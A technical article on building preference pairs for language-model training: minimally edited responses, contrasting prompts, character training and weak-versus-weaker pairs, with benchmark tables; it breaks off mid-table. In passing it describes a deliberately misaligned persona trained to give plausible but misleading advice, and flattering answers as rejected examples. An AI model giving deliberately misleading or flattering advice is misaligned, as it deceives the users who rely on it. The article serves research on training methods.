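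The idea is older than language models. For a 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, Patrick Winston studied how a program could learn concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. He explained the method in a 2010 lecture, starting with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The program then sees a non-arch whose description is the same except that the uprights no longer support the top. Since nothing else differs, it concludes that an arch must have that support. From another non-arch, in which the uprights touch, it learns that they must not touch. Winston called such examples near misses. When the program is shown an arch with a red top and told that it is still an arch, it learns that the top need not be white. According to Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example*, further true examples widen the definition, while near misses narrow it.

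Counterfactually augmented data applies similar reasoning to text. An editor changes a film review just enough to make it negative, for instance by replacing "gripping" with "tedious", and a classifier trains on both versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites Kaushik and colleagues (2019) for the technique.

Winston's program compared two descriptions and picked out the difference. DPO makes no such comparison, so minimal edits make the intended lesson easier to learn but do not guarantee that the model learns it. Very similar pairs also risk likelihood displacement.

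### Which response to edit, and who edits it

An editor can make a pair by improving a flawed response, so that the original becomes the rejected one, or by damaging a good response, so that the original becomes the chosen one. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, BMC, starts from an existing pair and asks GPT-4 to fix the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide. The fixed version then replaces the chosen response. They trained with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the tokens on which the two responses differ.

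| Edit | Question answering (% correct) | Mathematics (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the rejected response, with the chosen one as a guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Improve the rejected response, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Damage the chosen response, with the rejected one as a guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Damage the chosen response, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

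Improving a response mostly worked better than damaging one, by the widest margin on general instructions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models trained to write well are bad at imitating realistic mistakes. Another possible explanation is that when GPT-4 improves a response, it adds some of its quality to the chosen side of the pair, whereas damaging a response leaves the chosen side unchanged. This is plausible because Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses matters more than the gap between chosen and rejected ones.

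Correct responses are easier to damage in mathematics, where changing almost any number in a solution makes it wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that about three quarters of Qwen2-7B's mistakes were slips within a step, such as miscalculations or dropped terms. They had the model being trained insert such slips into its own correct solutions, one step at a time, by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. They discarded edits above a set edit distance. They also added an SFT term to guard against likelihood displacement, which applies only when the model gives a correct solution a lower probability than the reference model does.

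After training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 85.4% to 88.4% on the easier GSM8K. The training data also included ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so the edits account for only part of these gains. The 72-billion-parameter version gained one point on MATH and none on AIME24, a harder contest. Xu and colleagues say small mistakes were not what limited its performance on AIME24.

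The editor can also copy mistakes the model is known to make. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) describes a model that extracts structured labels from what patients write. Its developers examined the SFT model's errors on held-out data, then corrupted correct outputs by swapping a label for one often confused with it, deleting an entry or adding a false one.

The editor doesn't have to be the strongest model available. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the editor, the length-controlled win rate fell only from 22.4 to 21.8, still well above the 16.0 for ordinary DPO on the unedited pairs.

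### A worked example, and how to check an edit

Suppose a recipe assistant has to follow this rule: "When you suggest an ingredient, name any common allergen in it." A user asks what can replace the butter in oat bars.

- **Chosen:** "Use the same weight of tahini. Tahini contains sesame, a common allergen. Stir it in while the syrup is warm."
- **Rejected:** "Use the same weight of tahini. Tahini contains calcium, a useful mineral. Stir it in while the syrup is warm."

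Deleting the warning would also have broken the rule, but it would have made the rejected response shorter, and the model might have learned to prefer longer answers. The replacement sentence is true, has the same number of words and keeps the same tone.

One such pair is not enough to teach the rule, because the model could learn to avoid mentioning calcium instead. The developer needs many pairs with different replacement sentences. Some pairs should suggest an ingredient with no common allergen and put a needless warning in the rejected response. Otherwise, the model may start warning about everything.

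A word-by-word comparison of the two texts confirms that only three words changed. It cannot show whether the change in meaning was equally narrow. Wang and colleagues have a test for that, which they apply to pairs selected from many sampled responses, but which would work equally well on edits. One judge sees the criterion and scores how well each response meets it. A second judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Then

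attribution ratio = criterion gap / max(criterion gap, overall gap)

If the first judge gives the tahini responses 9 and 2 and the second gives them 8 and 7, the gaps are 7 and 1, and the ratio is 7/7 = 1. A pair with a criterion gap of 3 and an overall gap of 6 scores 0.5, which suggests that something besides the criterion separates the responses. Wang and colleagues discard pairs below 0.6. The test can miss an unrelated difference that caused the overall gap, because with a criterion gap of 7, the ratio is 1 whether the overall gap is 1 or 7.

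Removing this ratio from the selection procedure lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 35.00 to 31.33. On PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice, the score fell only from 47.89 to 46.65. Each figure comes from a single training run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as both judges, so the judges may share biases.

Errors also get through when a judge checks the pairs. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a model made pairs by weakening or correcting responses, or by sampling new ones, and a judge validated each pair. Purely synthetic pairs were 83% accurate, compared with 92% for pairs that included real user behavior.

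If a model has edited every chosen response and no rejected one, training can also reward the phrases that the editing model tends to use. Editing in both directions helps, because edited text then appears among both chosen and rejected responses. A developer can also have the same model rewrite the other response without changing the target feature. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for removing biases from reward models, uses similar controls. For example, it isolates the effect of verbosity by subtracting a matched control rewrite from the rewrite that changes verbosity. It also reserves a separate variable for whatever all rewrites have in common. An easier check is to train a small classifier to recognise edited responses from wording unrelated to the rule. If the classifier succeeds, the language model can probably learn the same cue.

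### CLAIR and the Stronger Preferred control

In August 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested how well a model learns from each of the four datasets whose similarity they had measured. To make the edited pairs, they first had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer the 32,000 prompts. They then instructed GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". It revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copied the parts that needed no correction. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. After dropping revisions with the wrong format or a large change in length, they had about 29,000 pairs. They call the method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions.

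The "minimal" edit in their printed example changes several things at once. Llama's response gives the number of Paris restaurants in a table of five as two, and the revision corrects it to three. The revision keeps the response's outline, but it also adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and drops a closing question to the user.

Two of the comparison datasets contain ordinary judged pairs, one on-policy and one off-policy. The third, Stronger Preferred, is the important control. As in the CLAIR dataset, its rejected responses come from Llama and its chosen responses from GPT-4-turbo, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch. If CLAIR worked only because a stronger model had written the chosen responses, this dataset should work too.

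D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses. Two were SFT on the chosen responses and DPO. A third, KTO-pair, compares each response's implicit reward with a measure of how far the whole model has drifted from its reference. The other two are versions of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which they introduced in the same paper.

### The two APO losses

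A chosen response can be worse than the model's own answers, as many in UltraFeedback probably are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Making a response worth 8 out of 10 more likely could harm a model that usually writes answers worth 9. APO therefore lets the developer specify which way each response should move. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the losses are

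APO-zero = −sigmoid(r_w) + sigmoid(r_l)

APO-down = sigmoid(r_w) − sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own outputs. When the chosen responses are worse, APO-down is more suitable. It lowers the likelihood of both responses, the rejected one more.

APO-zero weights the gradient for each response in proportion to sigmoid(r) · (1 − sigmoid(r)). This weight is 0.25 when r is zero and shrinks as r moves away from zero in either direction, so a response whose likelihood has already changed a lot has little further effect on the update. At the first step, both responses have a weight of 0.25, and APO-zero moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO. Training on a very similar pair can therefore still make the chosen response less likely at first.

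The two losses weight the responses differently later in training. Suppose the chosen reward has fallen to −0.5 and the rejected reward to −3. DPO still weights the two responses equally. APO-zero weights the chosen response at 0.235 and the rejected one at 0.045, so it pushes about five times as hard to bring the chosen response back up as to lower the rejected one.

At the first step, APO-down's two terms cancel for the chosen response, so it pushes only the rejected one down. Once the rejected reward reaches −2 with the chosen reward still at zero, the terms no longer cancel, and the chosen response gets a downward push of 0.25 − 0.105 = 0.145. In the experiments, DPO's rewards first followed those of APO-zero and later resembled those of APO-down.

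*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) extends APO-zero beyond text, including it among the losses for speech models for cases where the chosen responses are good examples to learn from.

### What CLAIR gained, and what might explain it

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions from older benchmarks, each with a known answer. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's response matches that answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% before this training, about 17 points below GPT-4-turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained it for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass. The table gives the best change in points among those 18 versions.

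| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, judged | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| On-policy, judged | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

CLAIR with APO-zero had the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The editing seems to matter, because in the control, pairing Llama's answers with GPT-4-turbo's unedited answers lowered the score by 1.70 points with the same loss and by 5.00 with DPO. SFT on those unedited answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, which probably differed in many ways unrelated to quality.

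The comparison with on-policy pairs is much less clear. With DPO, CLAIR gained only 0.55 points, while on-policy judged pairs gained 4.00. The two datasets have nearly the same Jaccard overlap, 43% for CLAIR and 39% for the on-policy pairs. (Jaccard overlap measures only shared tokens, although Wang and colleagues take the 43% as a measure of how well targeted CLAIR's edits are.) That small difference seems unlikely to explain CLAIR's three-point lead with APO-zero. CLAIR's differences may be more relevant, or its quality gaps may be wider. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how similar the pairs were but not how far apart they were in quality.

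The size of the lead is also uncertain. With 988 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points, and choosing the best of 18 versions on the test itself inflates every score in the table. Averaged over all 18 versions, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points, and the best on-policy average was 1.60. The results changed more on a second edition of the benchmark, which has different questions. With APO-zero, the best gain there was 5.95 for CLAIR and 5.35 for on-policy pairs. With DPO, it was 5.05 for CLAIR and 5.20 for on-policy pairs, so DPO's apparent failure on CLAIR had almost disappeared. The control still lost 3.10 points with DPO.

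The first edition's gain was also uneven. Accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA, which make up just over a quarter of the test, rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. That accounts for about 4 points of the 7.65-point gain. Accuracy on exam questions from MMLU, the second largest group, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy pairs did better, raising length-controlled win rate by up to 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers. They also doubt the length correction for models that always write longer answers than the baseline, because it then relies on an estimate of how good their shorter answers would be. Both points are fair, but the study gives a developer who cares about open-ended conversation little reason to prefer edited pairs to on-policy ones. All the results also come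 from one eight-billion-parameter model.

### Edited pairs on other models

Jiang and colleagues' BMC experiments, from the same month, are a partly independent test. In one set of runs, they trained with ordinary DPO on the edited pairs, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of their new loss.

| Model and test | DPO, original pairs | DPO, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
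| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, question answering | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 49.1 |

Edited pairs won five of the six comparisons, and they needed no special loss in these experiments. Part of the benefit for Llama-3-8B came from making its answers about a quarter shorter, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length correction fell slightly, from 14.8% to 14.4%. The experiments also lack a control like Stronger Preferred, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's contribution to the chosen responses.

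Two further results suggest that similar wording doesn't help by itself. Jiang and colleagues created similar pairs by having the model continue from the opening of the chosen response and using the result as the rejected response. DPO on these pairs did slightly worse than on the originals, 15.2 against 16.0 for Llama-3-8B. They also sorted the unedited UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and trained a model on each. The closest group reached a length-controlled win rate of 7.68, lower than the third closest at 10.50 and similar to the most distant at 7.91. After GPT-4 edited the closest group, training on it gave 10.82. It seems to matter more that the remaining differences make a response better.

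### Reward models trained on edited pairs

Edited pairs carry less risk for a reward model than in DPO, because a model that only scores responses cannot suffer likelihood displacement.

Srivastava and colleagues built a method called Crome on such pairs. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites UltraFeedback responses to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Each rewrite is paired with its original and labeled as chosen if it was improved or rejected if it was worsened. Srivastava and colleagues keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

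Even a careful edit has side effects. Making an explanation clearer often makes it longer, and the reward model may credit the length. To counter this, Crome also takes pairs of answers, edited and original, and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the correct result is a tie. With d for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d) ]

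This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Like Winston's red-topped arch, the tie pairs show which differences to ignore. Every version of Crome with some kind of tie pair did better on average than the version with edits alone. Using paraphrases as ties is risky because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, Crome raised the average accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with off-topic responses, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's improvement came on safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%), while accuracy on easy chat questions stayed near 98%. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, made the edits, the average was 85.2%. Crome also did better than the alternatives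 on 21 of 23 kinds of altered responses, such as reworded or cluttered ones, although its training did not deliberately include any of these alterations.

Other researchers use edits to find a reward model's weaknesses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes prompts that give an editor two scored responses and an attribute that might explain the difference in scores. The editor improves the lower-scoring response on that attribute or worsens the higher-scoring one. *DynaCF* (2026) instead changes surface cues while keeping the content, to detect pairs where a reward model relies on those cues. It keeps only edits that stay close to the original, and in mathematics and code it requires them to preserve numbers and other key elements.

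Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether better scoring leads to better answers. For each RewardBench prompt, Gemma-2-9B wrote 32 responses, and Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked one. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the other model's in 21.9%, and rated the rest as ties.

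## Making a pair with contrasting prompts

A developer can also make a pair by asking one model the same question twice, once with an instruction that favors a trait and once with an instruction that opposes it. The first answer becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one, without a judge reading either. The developer removes both instructions from the training data, leaving only the question and the two answers. Because the model writes both answers from scratch, they usually differ in more ways than a response and its edited version do. The label is correct only if the model followed the instructions.

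Suppose a developer wants a model to give frank feedback, and a user asks whether "I have always been passionate about logistics" is a good opening for a cover letter.

| Added instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Give a frank answer." | "It's weak. Most applicants claim to be passionate, so open with something you did, such as a delivery route you shortened." |
| "Give a flattering answer." | "It's wonderful. Your passion shines through, and any employer will want to read on." |
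| "Give a tactful answer." | "It's a good start. You could make it stronger by opening with something you did, such as a delivery route you shortened." |

The flattering answer is clearly worse than the frank one. The tactful answer is closer in quality, since it gives the same advice but hides how weak the sentence is. However, a model's answers vary between runs. On another run, the "frank" instruction might produce "It's fine, if a little general", while "tactful" produces a polite but clear account of the problem. The label would then wrongly favor the first answer. Such a reversal is much less likely when the opposing instruction is "flattering".

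*Just Say What You Want* (2024) lets developers adjust the strength of the opposing instruction. They use one prompt to request an answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and another to request an answer that deserves a lower score of their choice. If the model can tell the scores apart, requesting a 3 should produce an obviously bad answer, and requesting a 9 should produce one that is only slightly flawed.

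### Why weaker contrasts give worse labels

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) introduced the method and analyzed this trade-off with a simple model, in which each answer's true quality varies around its prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages are δ apart, the difference in quality between the answers has mean δ and standard deviation √2. The label is then correct with probability Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for four values of δ.

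| Distance between the prompts' averages | Correct labels | Pairs that differ in quality by 0.2 or less | Correct labels among those close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 57% |
| 1 | 76% | 9% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 11% | 51% |
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 50% |

Weakening the opposing prompt produces more close pairs, but the labels on those pairs are little better than chance. For comparison, Yang and colleagues consider a judge whose errors are as large as the natural variation between answers. When both answers come from the same prompt, this judge labels 75% of all pairs correctly and 53% of the close ones. By this comparison, a developer should stop relying on the prompts for labels once the average quality of their answers differs by less than about one standard deviation.

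### RLCD, the original experiment

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), introduced in July 2023, combines two older methods. In context distillation, a model answers with extra instructions in its prompt, and SFT then trains it to answer the same way without them. This gives the model good examples but no bad ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has a model judge pairs of answers, but two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so its choice may be close to random.

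Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of short descriptions for harmlessness, such as "harmless, helpful response" and "harmful, unhelpful response". They wrote one pair for helpfulness and a few for story outlines. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the description appears in parentheses just before the model's answer. To increase the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns.

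Apart from the intended contrast, the two prompts should be as similar as possible. A difference in formality, for example, could carry over into the answers, and training on the labels would then reward it. Yang and colleagues found that matching the wording often mattered more than strengthening the contrast. They matched the prompts less strictly for outlines, where one opposing prompt has the assistant announce an outline on a slightly different topic.

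They made pairs for about 40,000 prompts per task, once with LLaMA-7B and once with LLaMA-30B, both base models not trained to follow instructions. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which guided reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B. For the judged pairs, the same LLaMA models wrote and scored the answers. Context distillation used only RLCD's chosen answers. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers on 1,000 test prompts per task. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model's answers.

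| Data written by | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Judged pairs | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Judged pairs | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |

When the larger model generated the data, RLCD lost most of its advantage over judged pairs, though it still beat context distillation. Human raters compared 200 answers per task and scored RLCD and judged pairs almost equally on helpfulness at this size. They slightly preferred RLCD's outlines, but GPT-4 did not.

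To check the labels, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often it agreed with them.

| Data | Judge's labels on answers to one prompt | Prompt labels on answers to contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, harmlessness | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA-7B, helpfulness | 56% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B, harmlessness | 46% | 60% |
| LLaMA-30B, helpfulness | 66% | 74% |

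The prompt labels were better in every case but still often wrong. In the simple model above, labels that are correct 54% to 74% of the time would put the prompts' averages only 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations apart. The true distance may be larger, because the reward model also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues did not measure the pairs' similarity or quality gap directly.

One pair printed in the paper shows how a label can be wrong. A user asks how to vandalize someone's mailbox. Under the favorable prompt, LLaMA-30B writes that there are lots of ways it can help, then declines to give specific advice. Under the opposing prompt, it calls the request unethical, immoral and illegal and scolds the user. The label marks the first answer as better, though many people would probably prefer the second.

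Two further experiments help explain RLCD's advantage. In one, both answers came from the favorable prompt and a judge picked the better one. When LLaMA-7B generated the data, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81% to 90% of comparisons, so the favorable wording alone doesn't explain the gain. In the other, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the LLaMA models relabel them. With the 7B model, the original labels led to better answers in 86% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30B model, the figures were only 55% for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for outlines. Assigning labels by prompt therefore helped most when the judge was poor. Current models are much better judges, so a developer today has less reason to leave the labels unchecked.

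Later work used such pairs for DPO. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) also has the model score both responses in each pair. The loss then sets a larger target margin in implicit reward when the two scores are further apart, within fixed limits.

### Pairing a prompted answer with an unprompted one

Much recent work adds an instruction only when generating the chosen response. The rejected response is then a model's default answer, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a bad one. In an early example, *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 used the feedback users gave in real conversations to summarize what they wanted. A model given this summary wrote the chosen response, and a model without it wrote the rejected one.

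The same design is now used in character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality or set of values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. For each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately misaligned ones, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) wrote the rejected responses without it. They then trained the model on these pairs using DPO with an added SFT term.

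Because the chosen and rejected responses come from different models as well as different prompts, training on them also rewards whatever else distinguishes GLM's writing, much as it would if the developer had labeled responses by model size. Maiya and colleagues did not train on the chosen responses alone, so their results don't show how much the rejected ones contributed.

After DPO, each model went through SFT on 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked to a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues tested whether the persona would persist in a conversation that began out of character. The original model answered first, the trained model continued, and a classifier tried to identify the persona. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. It rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.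 Training on the preference pairs thus produced much of the effect, but the second stage made the persona more robust.

A persona can also affect what a model gets right. The misaligned constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so some chosen responses contained subtle errors. With this persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, compared with 65.3% for the loving one. According to *Side Effects of Character Training*, most models trained on such constitutions acquire the intended traits. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that character training can change how a model talks with little change in what it internally treats as true. Open Character Training had a somewhat greater effect, and the larger model tested began to adopt the persona's view of the world.

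Other developers generate both responses with the same model. For the safety data described in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers used a system prompt to make the SFT model refuse an unsafe request. This refusal became the chosen response, and the model's ordinary reply became the rejected one. The developers had also tried refusals written by people, but the SFT model assigned these low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals caused neither problem.

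In *Thomson* (2026), three open models rewrite the original answer to fit a constitution, and the original becomes the rejected response. Some groups still prompt for both responses instead of editing one to make the other. For *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote statements typical of people high and low in each of five personality traits.

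Context distillation, which uses no rejected responses, also remains in use. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. The model being trained answers without a constitution, while a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt assigns probabilities to the same text. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. When the researchers changed the format of the test questions, the best distilled Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by SFT or DPO on examples in the original format. On Gemma models, SFT and DPO did as well or better. The DPO pairs used the test's original format and the distillation data did not, so the results don't show that rejected responses are unnecessary.

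Pairing a prompted answer with an unprompted one works poorly if the model already has the trait, since the two answers may then be equally good. The constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) include a preference for six cheeses more common in America over six European ones. This arbitrary preference made the effect of training easier to measure than rules such as honesty, which the model already followed to some extent.

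### How these pairs go wrong, and how to notice

The two prompts often change more than the intended trait. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their harmlessness prompts because the trained model had started most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. With prompts about harmlessness alone, the model often gave safe answers that had nothing to do with the conversation. On helpfulness, RLCD's answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for the model trained on judged pairs from LLaMA-7B. Length is not always a fault, but the answer they chose to show RLCD's thoroughness wrongly lists the video camera among Edison's inventions.

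A developer can find many of these differences before training by comparing the average length, opening words and refusal rate of the chosen and rejected responses. A length limit like the one in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* removes the pairs most uneven in length.

A model trained for safety may refuse to act out a harmful trait, so refusals should be counted separately. If a refusal becomes the rejected response, training teaches the model to refuse less. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers sampled 150 answers for each end of many personality scales. For 18 of 54 harmful ends, an instruction that named only the trait produced fewer than ten answers that strongly showed it. Adding a fictional character with the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, produced at least ten for every harmful end. But a rejected response written this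 way may also imitate the character's voice, which adds another irrelevant difference that training could reward.

An instruction meant to improve answers can make them worse. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) drew two answers per prompt with a plain system prompt and two with a request for extreme detail, which was expected to produce better answers. A judge gave the plain answers higher average scores, 3.78 against 3.53 for the larger model and 3.25 against 2.79 for the smaller. The paper ranked the answers by a score that included the judge's ratings, so the failed instruction did not corrupt the labels. Labeling by prompt would probably have marked the worse answer as chosen in many pairs.

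Scoring both responses for the trait catches such failures. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of personas inside language models, used a judge to score answers to contrasting system prompts from 0 to 100, and kept only traits with enough pairs at least 50 points apart. Strict checks can discard most of the data. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) describes pairs meant to stop irrelevant user details from affecting a model's judgment of emotions. Checking each answer for correctness and bias, then filtering the pairs with a reward model, left about 20% of them.

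A strong opposing prompt can also make the rejected response a caricature of the unwanted behavior. If the model would never flatter a user so heavily without being told to, making that response even less likely may not change its ordinary behavior. DPO can still reduce its loss on such a pair, so the training curves may look good anyway. To find caricatures, a developer can remove the opposing instruction and compute the rejected response's average log-probability per token under the original model. If this average is far lower than for the model's ordinary answers, the opposing prompt is probably too strong. Using an unprompted answer as the rejected response keeps that response from being a caricature.

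Chosen responses can exaggerate a trait too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models odd habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Models that were only instructed to have the habit showed it on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, compared with an average of 0.14% for models trained to have it. When the researchers trained other models by SFT on the prompted models' answers, the rate was at most 3.2%. A developer should therefore include prompts where the trait doesn't belong and check that the chosen responses to them don't show it.

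Finally, a chosen response may mention its instructions. An answer that begins "Since you want me to be frank" makes sense beside the instruction, but the training data keeps that sentence without the instruction. The model may then learn to announce its frankness to users who never asked it to be frank. Maiya and colleagues used a system prompt that forbids the model to disclose its traits or comment on them, and they left GLM's reasoning out of the training data. Searching the chosen responses for the trait's name and for phrases from the instruction will find most remaining cases.

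## Pairing a weak model with a weaker one

A developer can also give the same prompt to two models of different strength and mark the stronger model's answer as chosen. This takes no special instructions and no judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen answers can be worse than what the trained model could write itself. Their hypothesis is that preference training follows the difference (the "delta") between the two responses, so a pair can improve a model that is already better than both.

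More exactly, they claim that for some natural pairs, SFT on the chosen response doesn't help or does harm, while preference training takes the model beyond the chosen response's quality. They do not claim this of every pair with a real quality gap.

The idea came from a pilot experiment on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed every response by a model that human voters rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the Llama model on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. The larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose to 64.5 with DPO.

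### Three bold sections preferred to two

Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring a response's quality as its number of bold section headings, which they could count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of bold sections and checked the counts automatically. The prompts in the training data included a request for "bolded sections" but no number. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

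| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote about 6 bold sections, so training it to imitate answers with 3 lowered the count. Training it to prefer answers with 3 sections to answers with 2 raised the count to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. The effect depended on the difference in section count between the chosen and rejected answers, because reversing the labels nearly eliminated bold sections and removing the difference changed almost nothing.

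A reader would not call 81 sections a great success, although it is one by the experiment's definition of quality. In one example, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model had put almost every word of some paragraphs in bold. Anyone who teaches a style with preference pairs risks a similar result, because a pair indicates which way the model should move but not where it should stop. A developer who wants a slightly warmer assistant and always prefers the warmer of two replies may end up with one that is too effusive.

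The training settings probably made the overshoot worse, since the researchers picked them on a validation set, presumably for the highest count. With gentler settings, the model would stop adding sections sooner. Including pairs on both sides of the target might also help, though they did not test this. If 3 sections beat 2 in some pairs and 3 beat 5 in others, adding more sections no longer satisfies all the labels. With either remedy, the developer should count the feature in answers sampled during training. SFT isn't precise either, as the jump from 9 sections to 24.6 shows.

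### From headings to general ability

General ability is harder to define, so Geng and colleagues next used model strength as a proxy for it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, so no chosen answer was better than its own. Its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the predicted directions.

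The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training a model to follow instructions. Its preference data came from strong models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which answered some 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o, which scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had a small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family write every rejected one. The table includes three of the 11 benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH.

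| Model | Average of 11 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
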